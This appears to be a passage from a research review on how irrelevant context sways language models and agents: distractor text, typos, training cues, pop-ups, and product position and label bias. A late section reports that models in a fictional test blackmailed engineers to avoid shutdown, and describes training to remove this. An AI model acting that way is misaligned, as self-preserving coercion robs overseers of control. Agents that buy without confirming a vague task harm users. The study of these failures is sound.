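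The study therefore meets the irrelevance and sensitivity conditions but gives no evidence that it meets the direction condition. Random strings of letters cannot have been a useful clue to the answers in training. The closest match in vision is the experiment in which a detector labeled a cat "dog" after experimenters filled the area around it with random noise.

Training still affects the instability. In OLMo 3, an open model with published intermediate versions, the instability grew during pretraining and again when the developers trained the model to follow instructions. Qwen3.5-9B and a Gemma 4 model also had higher worst-tail losses after instruction training than before it. For Gemma, the loss rose from 24.5 to 40.7 points on MMLU, an older benchmark, even though average accuracy improved by 20 points.

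### How unrelated text weakens an answer

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, tried to find where in a network irrelevant text does its damage. Their main example is the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is", with the correct answer "Berlin". They put different sentences before it and measured the change in the logit of "Berlin", the score that the model converts into a probability:

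| Sentence placed first | Change in the score of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

When the score of "Berlin" falls by 1.1, its odds against any word whose score stays the same drop to a third of their previous value. A fall of 2.3 cuts them to a tenth. The longer sentence about computers lowered the score almost as much as a false statement about the capital. Typical effects may be smaller, since *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found only a small drop in the correct answer's score after irrelevant or random text. It also found that related text can help. A Llama model continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football", but shifted to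 "Spanish" when a sentence about the language of Russia came first.

Kukreja and colleagues describe the following pathway:

1. Early layers add associated information to every important word. They do this for "Computers" as well as "Germany", and the information about Germany stays intact.
2. Some attention heads copy the irrelevant words to the last position in the text, from which the model predicts the next word. An attention head is one of the units in a layer that carry out attention.
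3. Heads that look for a suitable answer, such as a city, mostly pass over the irrelevant words.
4. Other heads, which the researchers call intrusion heads, shift some of their attention to the irrelevant text and contribute less to the correct answer.

Most of the loss in step 4 occurs because the question contributes less. Very little comes from the irrelevant words counting directly against "Berlin". A head's attention always adds up to 1, so irrelevant words can reduce the question's share. For example, a head might normally give 0.8 to the question and 0.2 to a marker at the start of the text. If irrelevant words take 0.3 and the rest keeps its proportions, the question receives only 0.56. This differs from the log-odds sum for cows and camels, where sand adds evidence for the wrong animal.

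The researchers tested the role of these heads by blocking them. They used simple factual questions to select about ten heads per model, or 1% of the total, and stopped those heads from moving information from the added text to the last position. In the example, this would return the question's share to 0.8. On two math tests and two reading comprehension tests, blocking the heads recovered between 49% and 63% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text. It also preserved most of the benefit of useful text, because the selected heads are mostly different from those that retrieve answers. Blocking 20 heads, including some that also retrieve answers, recovered only 31% of the lost accuracy.

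The researchers recovered 98% of the loss by replacing the model's entire internal state at the last position with the state from a run without irrelevant text. This high figure is not very surprising, because the replacement state already contains most of what the undisturbed model had computed. The result shows that the damage passes through the last position, but it doesn't show that the ten heads cause most of it.

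The main tests used four models of about 7 billion parameters that had not been further trained to follow instructions, so the same heads may not explain the behavior of larger models. The pathway also depends partly on copying recognizable words, but the nonsense strings in *The Illusion of Robustness* share almost no words with the question or answer. The study meets the irrelevance and sensitivity conditions, but the direction condition remains untested because the researchers did not examine where in training the heads' behavior came from.

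### An unrelated story before a moral choice

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested whether the emotional tone of irrelevant text or pictures changes a model's answers to moral questions. They collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. An unpleasant story might describe a foul smell, and an unpleasant picture might show garbage. They placed one story or picture before each question and measured how the probabilities of the possible answers changed.

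One benchmark contains 687 clear-cut moral choices, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. Llama-3.2-3B was 30 points less likely to choose the moral action with an unpleasant story than with no story. But compared with a neutral story, the drop was at most 9 points for any model. Neutral stories therefore caused at least two-thirds of Llama's drop on their own, so the unpleasant content cannot explain that part. The neutral stories are a control, like the Mixed-Same pictures in ImageNet-9.

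On a second benchmark, models judged other people's everyday behavior. Unpleasant stories made Gemma-3-4B more likely to call the behavior wrong, by 48 points compared with no story and 53 points compared with a neutral one. On a third benchmark of longer posts from an online forum, the stories also changed the verdicts, but the direction of the change varied across models.

Telling the models to ignore morally irrelevant details did not reliably reduce the effect, and it increased the effect in two of them. Reasoning did not help Qwen3-4B much either. In one case, its reasoning treated an earlier experience with a messy roommate as a clue to what the person would probably do next. This is a sensible way to predict behavior, even if it is a poor way to judge what is right. So whether the story is irrelevant depends on how the model interprets the task. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that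 moral irrelevance is subjective.

The study meets the sensitivity condition and, with that reservation, the irrelevance condition. It comes closer to meeting the direction condition than the study with nonsense text does, because unpleasant stories usually led to harsher judgments and worse choices. The researchers suggest that stories in the training data often use bad experiences to excuse bad behavior, but they did not check this. Most of the models were small, and the effects were consistently smaller for GPT-4.1, the largest one tested.

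### Typing errors in the question

Typing errors also change a model's answers, but they alter the question itself rather than its surroundings. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares typing errors with filler words such as "um". Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on school math was 84.5% on the unaltered questions. With errors in 10% of the words, it fell to 70.6% when one letter was replaced by its neighbor on the keyboard, and to 56.9% when two adjacent letters were swapped. With filler words, accuracy was 84.0%.

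A misspelled word breaks into unusual tokens, which then receive more of the model's attention than they should. Added length does not explain the drop in accuracy, because filler words lengthened the problems about as much but did less harm. Keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy on four benchmarks by 9 points without reasoning and by 15 points with it.

A typing error is like damage to the object in an image rather than a swap of its background, so these results are not evidence of context leakage. An error in a number might even change the correct answer, and damaged numbers accounted for most of the failures on school math. Adding filler words is closer to changing the background, but Zhu and colleagues report only average accuracy for them, and gains and losses on individual questions could cancel out in that average.

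### Text cues that match a learned association

To test the direction condition, researchers need text with a known association to some answer. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) calls the effect of such associations semantic leakage. When given a prompt about a man who likes yellow and asked to complete a sentence about his job, GPT-4o wrote that he was a school bus driver. When the prompt said that he likes koalas, it gave his favorite food as eucalyptus leaves. All 13 models in the study showed semantic leakage more often than expected by chance.

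The models might give these answers because they are building a coherent picture of one person. To rule this out, Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, wrote that Henry likes koalas and asked about Michael's favorite food. The leakage persisted in all nine models they tested, and in four it was stronger than when the prompt described only one person.

Chen and colleagues then asked for the likely gender of someone who had walked past a place such as a cosmetics store. When the person was simply walking down the street, 14% of answers were "female". Walking past something associated with women raised this to 35%. Across all the associations, walking past had 73% as much effect as shopping there or otherwise taking part. The researchers confirmed each association with word statistics from a large collection of text, though not the models' own training data. This check makes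 the experiment the closest match to the direction condition among the tests with ordinary models.

The comparison with object recognition is still imperfect, because the question has no correct answer. The word "someone" gives no evidence of gender, so even a weak association can decide the result in a log-odds sum. Letting the surroundings override the strong visual evidence in a picture of a cow is a more serious failure.

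In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) created the correlation themselves by fine-tuning OLMo 2 models on facts about places, people, organizations and creative works, using a different sentence pattern for each kind of relation. The largest model completed 94% of the facts correctly with the usual pattern, but only 40% with a pattern from another subject area. Accuracy with the usual pattern was still 93% when they replaced key words with their opposites.

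The direction condition clearly holds, because the researchers built the correlation into the training data. The irrelevance condition is less certain, because the sentences indicated only that two things were related. The pattern may therefore have been the model's best clue to which relation each sentence described.

Shaib and colleagues also report drops for GPT-4o, but this evidence is weaker because they did not know whether its training data contained the patterns. They also sorted the patterns by whether the model had answered correctly with them, so it would be likely to score lower on reworded versions of the patterns that had led to wrong answers.

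Accidental correlations of this kind also affect commercial models. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13. The model replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. They argue that developers use many separate datasets to teach different behaviors, and that a model can learn to link a behavior, such as contradicting the user, to an incidental feature of the wording. They traced many such failures in Tülu 3 to particular patterns in its public training data. The misleading cue is part of the question, so it is more like a watermark on an object than the scenery behind it.

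An experiment with edited training data provides the strongest evidence that a training correlation can give an arbitrary word its effect. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found that starting Olmo-3-7B's answers with a period, a blank line and "Okay" raised its accuracy on a set of math problems from 42% to 78%. In one stage of its training data, 83% of the artificially generated reasoning examples began with "Okay". The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data for that stage and repeated a shortened version of the training. Starting answers with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% accuracy, compared with 2.4% after the same training on unedited data.

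They could also reverse a cue's effect. In another version of the training data, they replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay". After this training, when they started an answer with "Okay", the model wrote a new question instead of solving the problem, and accuracy fell to 0.2%. A similar edit made the instruction "Think duck duck goose" about as effective as "Think step by step".

This experiment comes closest to meeting all three conditions, because the words have no bearing on the correct answers and changing the training data changed their effect as predicted. But the cue determines what kind of text the model writes, not which wrong answer it gives. In an exact counterpart to the cow on sand, an unrelated passage would have accompanied one answer in training and would then make the model more likely to give that answer to a question it could otherwise get right.

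## Language agents whose actions follow the surroundings

A language agent is a language model that takes a sequence of actions in an environment, such as a website or a code repository. At each step, it receives a description of its task and a record of the situation, then chooses its next action. That record, the agent's scene, may include a screenshot or a list of files, tool output, and the agent's earlier steps.

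A classifier can ignore the grass behind a cow, but an agent needs much of its scene to know which buttons exist and what it has already done. *Caution for the Environment* (2024) therefore divides screen content into what is useful for the goal and what is irrelevant to it. It labels an agent's action "gold" if the action serves the goal, "distracted" if it follows the irrelevant content, and "invalid" if it isn't available. These labels distinguish agents misled by their surroundings from agents that failed in other ways.

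Unlike a misclassification, an agent's mistake changes the scene for its next step. Suppose the surroundings have an independent 3% chance of changing the agent's choice at each of 20 steps. At least one choice then changes in 46% of runs. If the agent repairs half of these mistakes, 26% of runs still contain an unrepaired one.

Earlier steps also stay in the record, where the agent may treat them as evidence of what the user wants. In one test, a shopping agent's record lacked the task description but showed that the agent had just selected grey curtains. Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the goal was not stated, inferred from the click that grey must have been a requirement, and bought the curtains.

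### Acting without a task

The curtain example comes from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*. They took 400 situations from recorded runs in three text-based environments: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (school science experiments) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). They replaced every copy of the task description with "xxxx" and kept the history, the current observation and the available actions. The prompt asked each model to think first, then either choose an action or ask the user a question. Each of the five models responded ten times to every situation. The table shows how often they acted:

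| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |

In the remaining responses, the models asked for the task or gave no readable answer.

Some models acted much more often when the scene suggested a specific next step. An agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe will probably open the safe next, whereas one that has only picked up the phone still has to choose where to go. GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of responses in the first kind of ALFWorld situation and 28.9% in the second. In ScienceWorld, the rates were 60% and 2%. The suggestion made little difference to Qwen3-8B, which acted in over 95% of responses in both kinds of ALFWorld situation.

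The two groups contain different situations, so the comparison is not a counterfactual test. Liu and colleagues also describe the grouping in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld as exploratory. In WebShop, where they fixed the groups before collecting responses, GPT-5.6-Sol's rates were much closer, at 100% and 89%.

### A reasonable guess or context leakage?

When the task is "xxxx", the scene is the only evidence of what the user wants, and it is often good evidence. The recorded runs had real tasks, so a phone carried to a safe probably belonged there. In the log-odds sum for cows and camels, the task adds nothing and the scene determines the result. The test therefore doesn't meet the irrelevance condition, and neither does a test that pastes a tiny smear of brown pixels onto sand.

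The prompt also allowed the models to ask questions but didn't tell them to prefer asking, and some actions would have made sense for many possible tasks. When Qwen3-8B acknowledged that an ALFWorld task was unclear and acted anyway, a second model judged that only 48% of its actions depended on the missing details, compared with 99% in WebShop.

Acting on a good guess can still be a bad decision, because buying the wrong curtains costs the user money and asking a question would have taken very little effort. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acknowledged the missing requirements in 920 of its 960 WebShop actions, and all 920 depended on those requirements. This is better described as a failure to ask than as context leakage.

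Liu and colleagues also ran whole episodes in which the task was damaged rather than missing. The models could ask for the original, but in 82% of 2,250 episodes they never did. For GPT-5.6-Sol, the harm from not asking depended on what was missing. In ALFWorld, the damage was mild, such as "kettle shelf" for "put a kettle in the shelf". The model never asked, and its success rate fell only from 94.7% to 90.0%. In ScienceWorld, the damage removed information such as which result belonged in which box, and the success rate fell from 84% to 52%. The model never asked in 59 of the 62 episodes that it completed with the full task but not with the damaged one.

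### Keeping the scene and changing the task

A second test gives the agent a clear task that conflicts with what the scene suggests. Liu and colleagues kept the scene from a recorded run but replaced the task with one for which the recorded action was wrong. If the original run selected a blue product, for example, the new task might ask for a red one. They counted how often a model still chose the recorded action. Bombari and Mondelli's test for image models similarly keeps a photograph's background and replaces the object.

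The researchers applied this test to seven open models before and after fine-tuning on recorded runs. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.4% → 21.1% | 0.5% → 10.2% | 10.0% → 8.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% → 18.9% | 1.0% → 9.1% | 6.3% → 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% → 42.9% | 0.0% → 16.3% | 0.1% → 19.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 6.0% → 55.0% | 2.2% → 33.1% | 4.9% → 22.9% |

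The share of wrong recorded actions rose during training in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. Some of the rise could reflect models learning the answer format, because unreadable answers counted as not matching. But models usually learn a format early, and most of the rise came later. In ALFWorld, for example, Ministral-8B's share rose from 14% after 20 training steps to 55% after 800.

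Liu and colleagues offer an explanation similar to the one for cows and grass. A model can predict a recorded purchase by checking the product against the task, or by continuing a familiar sequence of clicks. Both methods fit the training data, so training alone does not ensure that the model checks the task. Consistent with this, the models' attention to the words of the task fell during fine-tuning, while attention to the current observation rose. This evidence is only suggestive, because later words in the prompt can also carry information about the task.

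When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples in which every response began by repeating the task, the share of wrong recorded actions still rose. In one case, the model correctly wrote that two cellphones belonged in the safe, then put the one it was holding in a drawer.

This is stronger evidence of a learned shortcut than the test with "xxxx", because the task is complete and the chosen action is definitely wrong. The rise during fine-tuning also shows that training contributed. But the scene never changes, so the test doesn't directly show that the model responds to it. A model might repeat "buy now" because that action is common in the training data, whatever the page shows. To meet the direction condition, someone would also have to identify which feature of the scene predicted the action in training.

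### Training on a second task

To make models depend more on the task, Liu and colleagues propose task-perturbed negative log-likelihood (TPNLL). Negative log-likelihood measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so a lower value means a better prediction. For each training example, they calculate it twice for the same recorded response, once with the correct task and once with a similar but different task. The ratio of the two values is

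ρ = *L*(other task) / *L*(correct task)

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. A ratio near 1 means that changing the task hardly affects how well the model predicts the response. If ρ₀ is the ratio before fine-tuning, the training loss becomes

total loss = ordinary loss + 0.3 × average of max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ)

Suppose that before fine-tuning, the values are 2.0 for the correct task and 2.4 for the other one, so ρ₀ is 1.2. If fine-tuning lowers both to 0.5, the model predicts the response much better but no longer uses the task. The ratio is then 1, so the example adds 0.3 × log 1.2, or about 0.05, to the loss. If the values fall to 0.5 and 0.6 instead, the ratio is still 1.2 and there is no penalty.

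On kinds of tasks absent from training, Qwen3-8B's average success rate was 42.5% with ordinary fine-tuning and 47.6% with TPNLL. The rate rose from 47.1% to 52.6% for Qwen3-14B and from 36.8% to 40.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Each figure is an average over three training runs, and some differences in single environments are no larger than the variation between runs. When the other task was chosen at random instead of for its similarity, success was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because a model can reject a response to an unrelated task without learning anything about the details.

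The models also repeated wrong recorded actions less often, though they still repeated some. In a version for reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the outcomes of its own attempts, Qwen3-4B's share in ALFWorld rose from 1.4% to 12.6% with ordinary training and to 8.6% with the new method. In WebShop, it rose from 10.0% to 34.8% and 28.4%, respectively.

### Distractions on the screen

Tests with distracting screens are closer to a background swap, because the task stays the same while the screen changes. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on 207 web and phone tasks, with and without everyday disturbances such as pop-ups, late-loading pages and incoming calls. Six of the agents ran on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had three attempts at a task, which counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

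Every agent solved fewer tasks with the disturbances. The best web agent's success rate fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, and the weakest's from 31.3% to 17.9%. There were only 35 phone tasks. Both phone agents solved 14 of them (40.0%) without disturbances, but with disturbances one solved 9 (25.7%) and the other 3 (8.6%).

Many of the disturbances were relevant to the next action. If a pop-up covers a button, the agent has to close it before clicking the button, so the pop-up is more like an object blocking the view of a cow than the sand behind it. Disturbances to timing reduced success by 35% of its original level, while those that mainly changed the screen's appearance reduced it by 16%. Even the second group included overlays that hide part of the screen. The overall drop in success therefore reflects both distraction and extra work.

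Wu and colleagues also compared the agents' actions with and without disturbances. They counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of steps into the other, then divided by the length of the undisturbed sequence. The average was 0.81 even when the agent succeeded both times, so the sequences differed greatly. Some of this difference may be chance, since an agent can act differently on two identical screens. The main results do not include the same measurement for two undisturbed runs, which would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

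OSWorld-Noisy, a test introduced in *ENVS* (2026), has a stricter design. While an agent works on a computer task, a program creates any of 153 kinds of disturbance, imitating a harmless user who takes notes in another window or triggers a notification. The program never types or clicks in windows it didn't open, never touches files that affect the score, and causes only problems that the agent can undo in a few actions. These rules keep every task solvable, but the program still occasionally covers or moves the agent's own window, so the activity in other windows best meets the irrelevance condition.

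*D-GARA* (2025) interrupted phone agents in the middle of tasks, and their success rate fell by more than 17.5% on average. The rate for AgentCPM-GUI-8B, a model trained specifically to operate phones, fell from 59.9% to 27.0%. The drop was smaller for larger general models such as GPT-4o. All of these models are now old.

It is unclear whether a text description of the screen protects an agent. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) cites evidence that agents are more robust when they receive an accessibility tree, a structured list of the items on the screen, along with the screenshot. But Wu and colleagues found that the disturbances affected some agents with structured descriptions much more than others. Their seven agents also differed in many other ways, so neither result settles the question.

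None of these tests meets the direction condition. An agent may click a pop-up because training associated pop-ups with clicking, or because it misread a crowded screen, and a lower success rate is consistent with both.

### Where a product stands on the page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three models a shopping page with eight products in two rows of four and asked them to buy one. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and promotional tags so they could estimate the effect of each separately.

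Position had a large effect on which product the models chose. If all eight products were identical, a model with no preference for any position would choose each one 12.5% of the time. The estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time and the one in the second column of the top row about 27% of the time. GPT-4.1 preferred the top left corner, and Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the third column of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. The effect also persisted when the models received a plain text list, so the layout of the picture was not the only cause.

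The researchers assigned positions at random in this experiment, so position was irrelevant, but nothing in the models' input showed this. A real shop may put its most suitable products first, which would make position a reasonable clue, much as grass is a reasonable clue to a cow. Choosing the first of several identical products is not a mistake, so position is a problem only if it outweighs real differences between products.

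In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much being listed first affects a model's choice between two matched products. They raised the price of one product until the model chose it only half the time. GPT-4o chose the first product in 56.3% of trials overall, and in about 65% when the descriptions gave it little information. But for the models that responded strongly to price, being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price. For GPT-4o mini it was worth 14%, and for two small models more than 80%.

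The figures of 3.2% and 14% are far below the estimates of Allouah and colleagues, in which a product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price and Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 would still buy it as often. The models and layouts differ, but so does the strength of the evidence competing with position. In the pairs, the two products were otherwise equivalent, so the agent had no reason to pay more. On the page of eight, the products also differed in brand, rating and reviews, so price carried less weight. The price increase that a better position can offset therefore depends on how else the products differ.

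Added text can also change an agent's choice. When Buecheler and colleagues added a neutral factual sentence to one of two equally priced products, GPT-4o chose that product almost every time, but it stopped preferring the product once the price rose by about 2%. A recommendation by "audio experts" offset a price increase of about 20% on headphones but only 1.9% on a coffee machine, so GPT-4o gave little weight to praise from the wrong kind of expert. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) likewise found that simple promotional cues dominate agents' choices when prices and ratings give no reason to prefer a product.

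### The letter on the label

In many tests, the first product is also the one labeled "A", so a preference for the position could really be a preference for the letter. Kim, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Seeing Like a Shopper*, separated the two with pictures of shelves that held 12 products. Each product appeared once in every position, and the letters followed reading order, reverse order or a random order. The researchers then fitted a model in which the score of each option is a sum:

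score = effect of the letter + effect of the position + effect of the product

Labeling an option A multiplied the odds that the model would choose it by 2.3 for Qwen3.8-Flash, 3.5 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 8.8 for GPT-6 Luna, compared with an average letter. If the other 11 letters were equally attractive, a factor of 8.8 would raise an option's probability from 8% to 44%. When the labels ran from M to X, the first letter, M, raised the odds far less, so the models were not just choosing whichever label came first.

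All three models also preferred the top shelf, by 0.66 to 1.18 in log-odds, compared with 0.11 for people choosing from shelf photographs. When Kim and colleagues turned the picture upside down, Qwen3.8-Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 preferred the bottom shelf, which was now at the top of the picture. Their preference therefore depended on a shelf's position in the picture rather than on the shelf itself.

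A clear task outweighed both effects. When the shopper had a specific need that only one product met, the three models chose that product on 90 to 96% of shelves, regardless of its position or letter. The surroundings had little influence when the evidence was strong, as with large, sharp objects in photographs.

The letter test meets the first two conditions better than any other experiment with shopping models, because the letters are arbitrary and the models' choices follow them. It plausibly meets the direction condition too, since A may often be the right or the first answer in training texts, but the researchers did not check this. The test also covers only a single choice, so it cannot show what happens over a sequence of actions. An agent that has put product A in its basket may later treat that choice as the user's preference, as in the curtain example.

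### Rewards learned from demonstrations

Robots can pick up irrelevant features while learning what counts as success, before they choose any action. In inverse reinforcement learning, a robot watches people perform a task and infers a reward, a score for how desirable each situation is. It then looks for movements with a high total reward. Suppose a person guides a robot arm around a laptop, and the path happens to pass close to another person. The robot could infer that it should avoid the laptop, stay near people, or move in curves, because the demonstration fits each rule equally well, as in the stars and moons example.

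Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use language to choose between them. Their robot carries a coffee mug across a table, and 19 numbers describe each situation, including the positions of the arm, the laptop and a person. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marks each number *j* as relevant (*m*ⱼ = 1) or irrelevant (*m*ⱼ = 0). Training then adds a penalty if the reward *r* changes when an irrelevant number does:

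masking loss = average over situations of Σⱼ (1 − *m*ⱼ) |*r*(*s*⁽ʲ⁾) − *r*(*s*)|

Here *s* is the original situation and *s*⁽ʲ⁾ is the same situation with random noise added to number *j*. During training, the sum works like a small counterfactual test, penalizing any effect on the reward from changing one irrelevant feature at a time.

In simulation, the method ranked pairs of movements correctly up to 15% more often than an earlier method that used the instruction only as an extra input. The earlier method needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to perform comparably. Deleting the numbers marked irrelevant worked worse when the language model had marked them, because this also removed any relevant number it had marked by mistake. With the penalty, the robot could still learn to use such a number if the demonstrations supported it.

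The researchers also trained the method on 1,200 demonstrations with a real robot arm. Noise in the irrelevant numbers changed the reward less than under the earlier method, which is unsurprising because the training penalizes almost exactly this. The movements that the learned rewards favoured are better evidence. Their shortfall in true reward from the best available movement was 45% smaller than that of the earlier method's choices when a language model marked which numbers were relevant, and 59% smaller when the marks were perfect.

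These experiments meet the irrelevance condition by design, since the researchers know which features each person cares about. The noise test shows that the reward is sensitive to noise, but not that it changes in the direction of an accidental pattern in the demonstrations. Random noise can also create situations unlike any in training, where a network may be unstable for other reasons.

### Good behaviour that stays in the training setting

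Developers also train agents to behave well, but that training may work only in settings similar to those used in training. In an earlier test, models from several companies faced fictional workplace dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to train this behaviour out of older Claude models. Training on cases similar to the test improved the models' scores on that test but not their results in separate audits.

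Training on the reasons for good behaviour generalised further. In one experiment, models learned to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Their own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though they had not faced the dilemmas themselves during this training. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped.

One explanation is that training on similar cases teaches a shortcut. A model might learn to be cautious when it sees a fictional company, a threatened shutdown and a convenient secret, without learning why blackmail is wrong. The reasons blackmail is wrong would be more like a core feature, because they apply in any setting. Another possible explanation is that the training covered too few kinds of problem to teach anything general, even if the model never used an incidental feature of the scene.

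The audits cannot separate these explanations because they change the problem as well as the surroundings, and the right action may change too. Like the new sites in the camera-trap study, they show the effect of a distribution shift without isolating its cause. A counterfactual test would keep the same dilemma and change only incidental details, such as the company's name or the format of its emails.

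Training on documents can also have narrow effects. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model trained on documents about misaligned AI during midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and the final training. The model became less aligned in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. On more realistic chat and agent tests, whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AI made little difference. This too shows a limit to how far the effects of training carry over, but it doesn't identify a feature of the scene that controls the behaviour.

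### An experiment that could show a learned shortcut

What these studies of agents lack is a test in which a known correlation from training predicts which wrong action an irrelevant feature will cause. An experimenter could create one by fine-tuning copies of the same agent on a simulated shop. Each task would state clearly whether the user wants standard or express delivery, and each page would show a banner of either the sea or a mountain:

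1. For the first copy, the sea banner accompanies express delivery in 95% of the training runs, and the mountain banner accompanies standard delivery just as often.
2. For the second copy, the pairing is reversed.
3. For the third copy, the banners are unrelated to delivery.

The test would stop each agent just before it chooses the delivery and change only the banner, keeping the task, the history and the rest of the page the same. Each version would need many repetitions because the agents' choices are partly random. If the agents have learned the shortcut, the sea banner should make the first copy choose express more often and the second copy less often, with no consistent effect on the third. If the banner were merely distracting, there would be no reason to expect opposite effects on the first two copies. The study of Olmo-3-7B used similar logic when it edited the training data to give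 the word "chicken" the effect of "okay".

The experimenter could then make the request vaguer, for example by saying that the user wants the parcel "soon". If evidence from the request and the banner combines additively, as it does from the animal and the background for cows and camels, the banner should then have more effect on the agent's action.

A final test would measure whether the mistake persists after the banner is gone. Once the agent had chosen the wrong delivery option, the experimenter would remove the banner and let the agent continue. If the agent went on to pay without correcting the option, its earlier choice would be enough to sustain the error. If it corrected the option first, the banner would have affected only one step.
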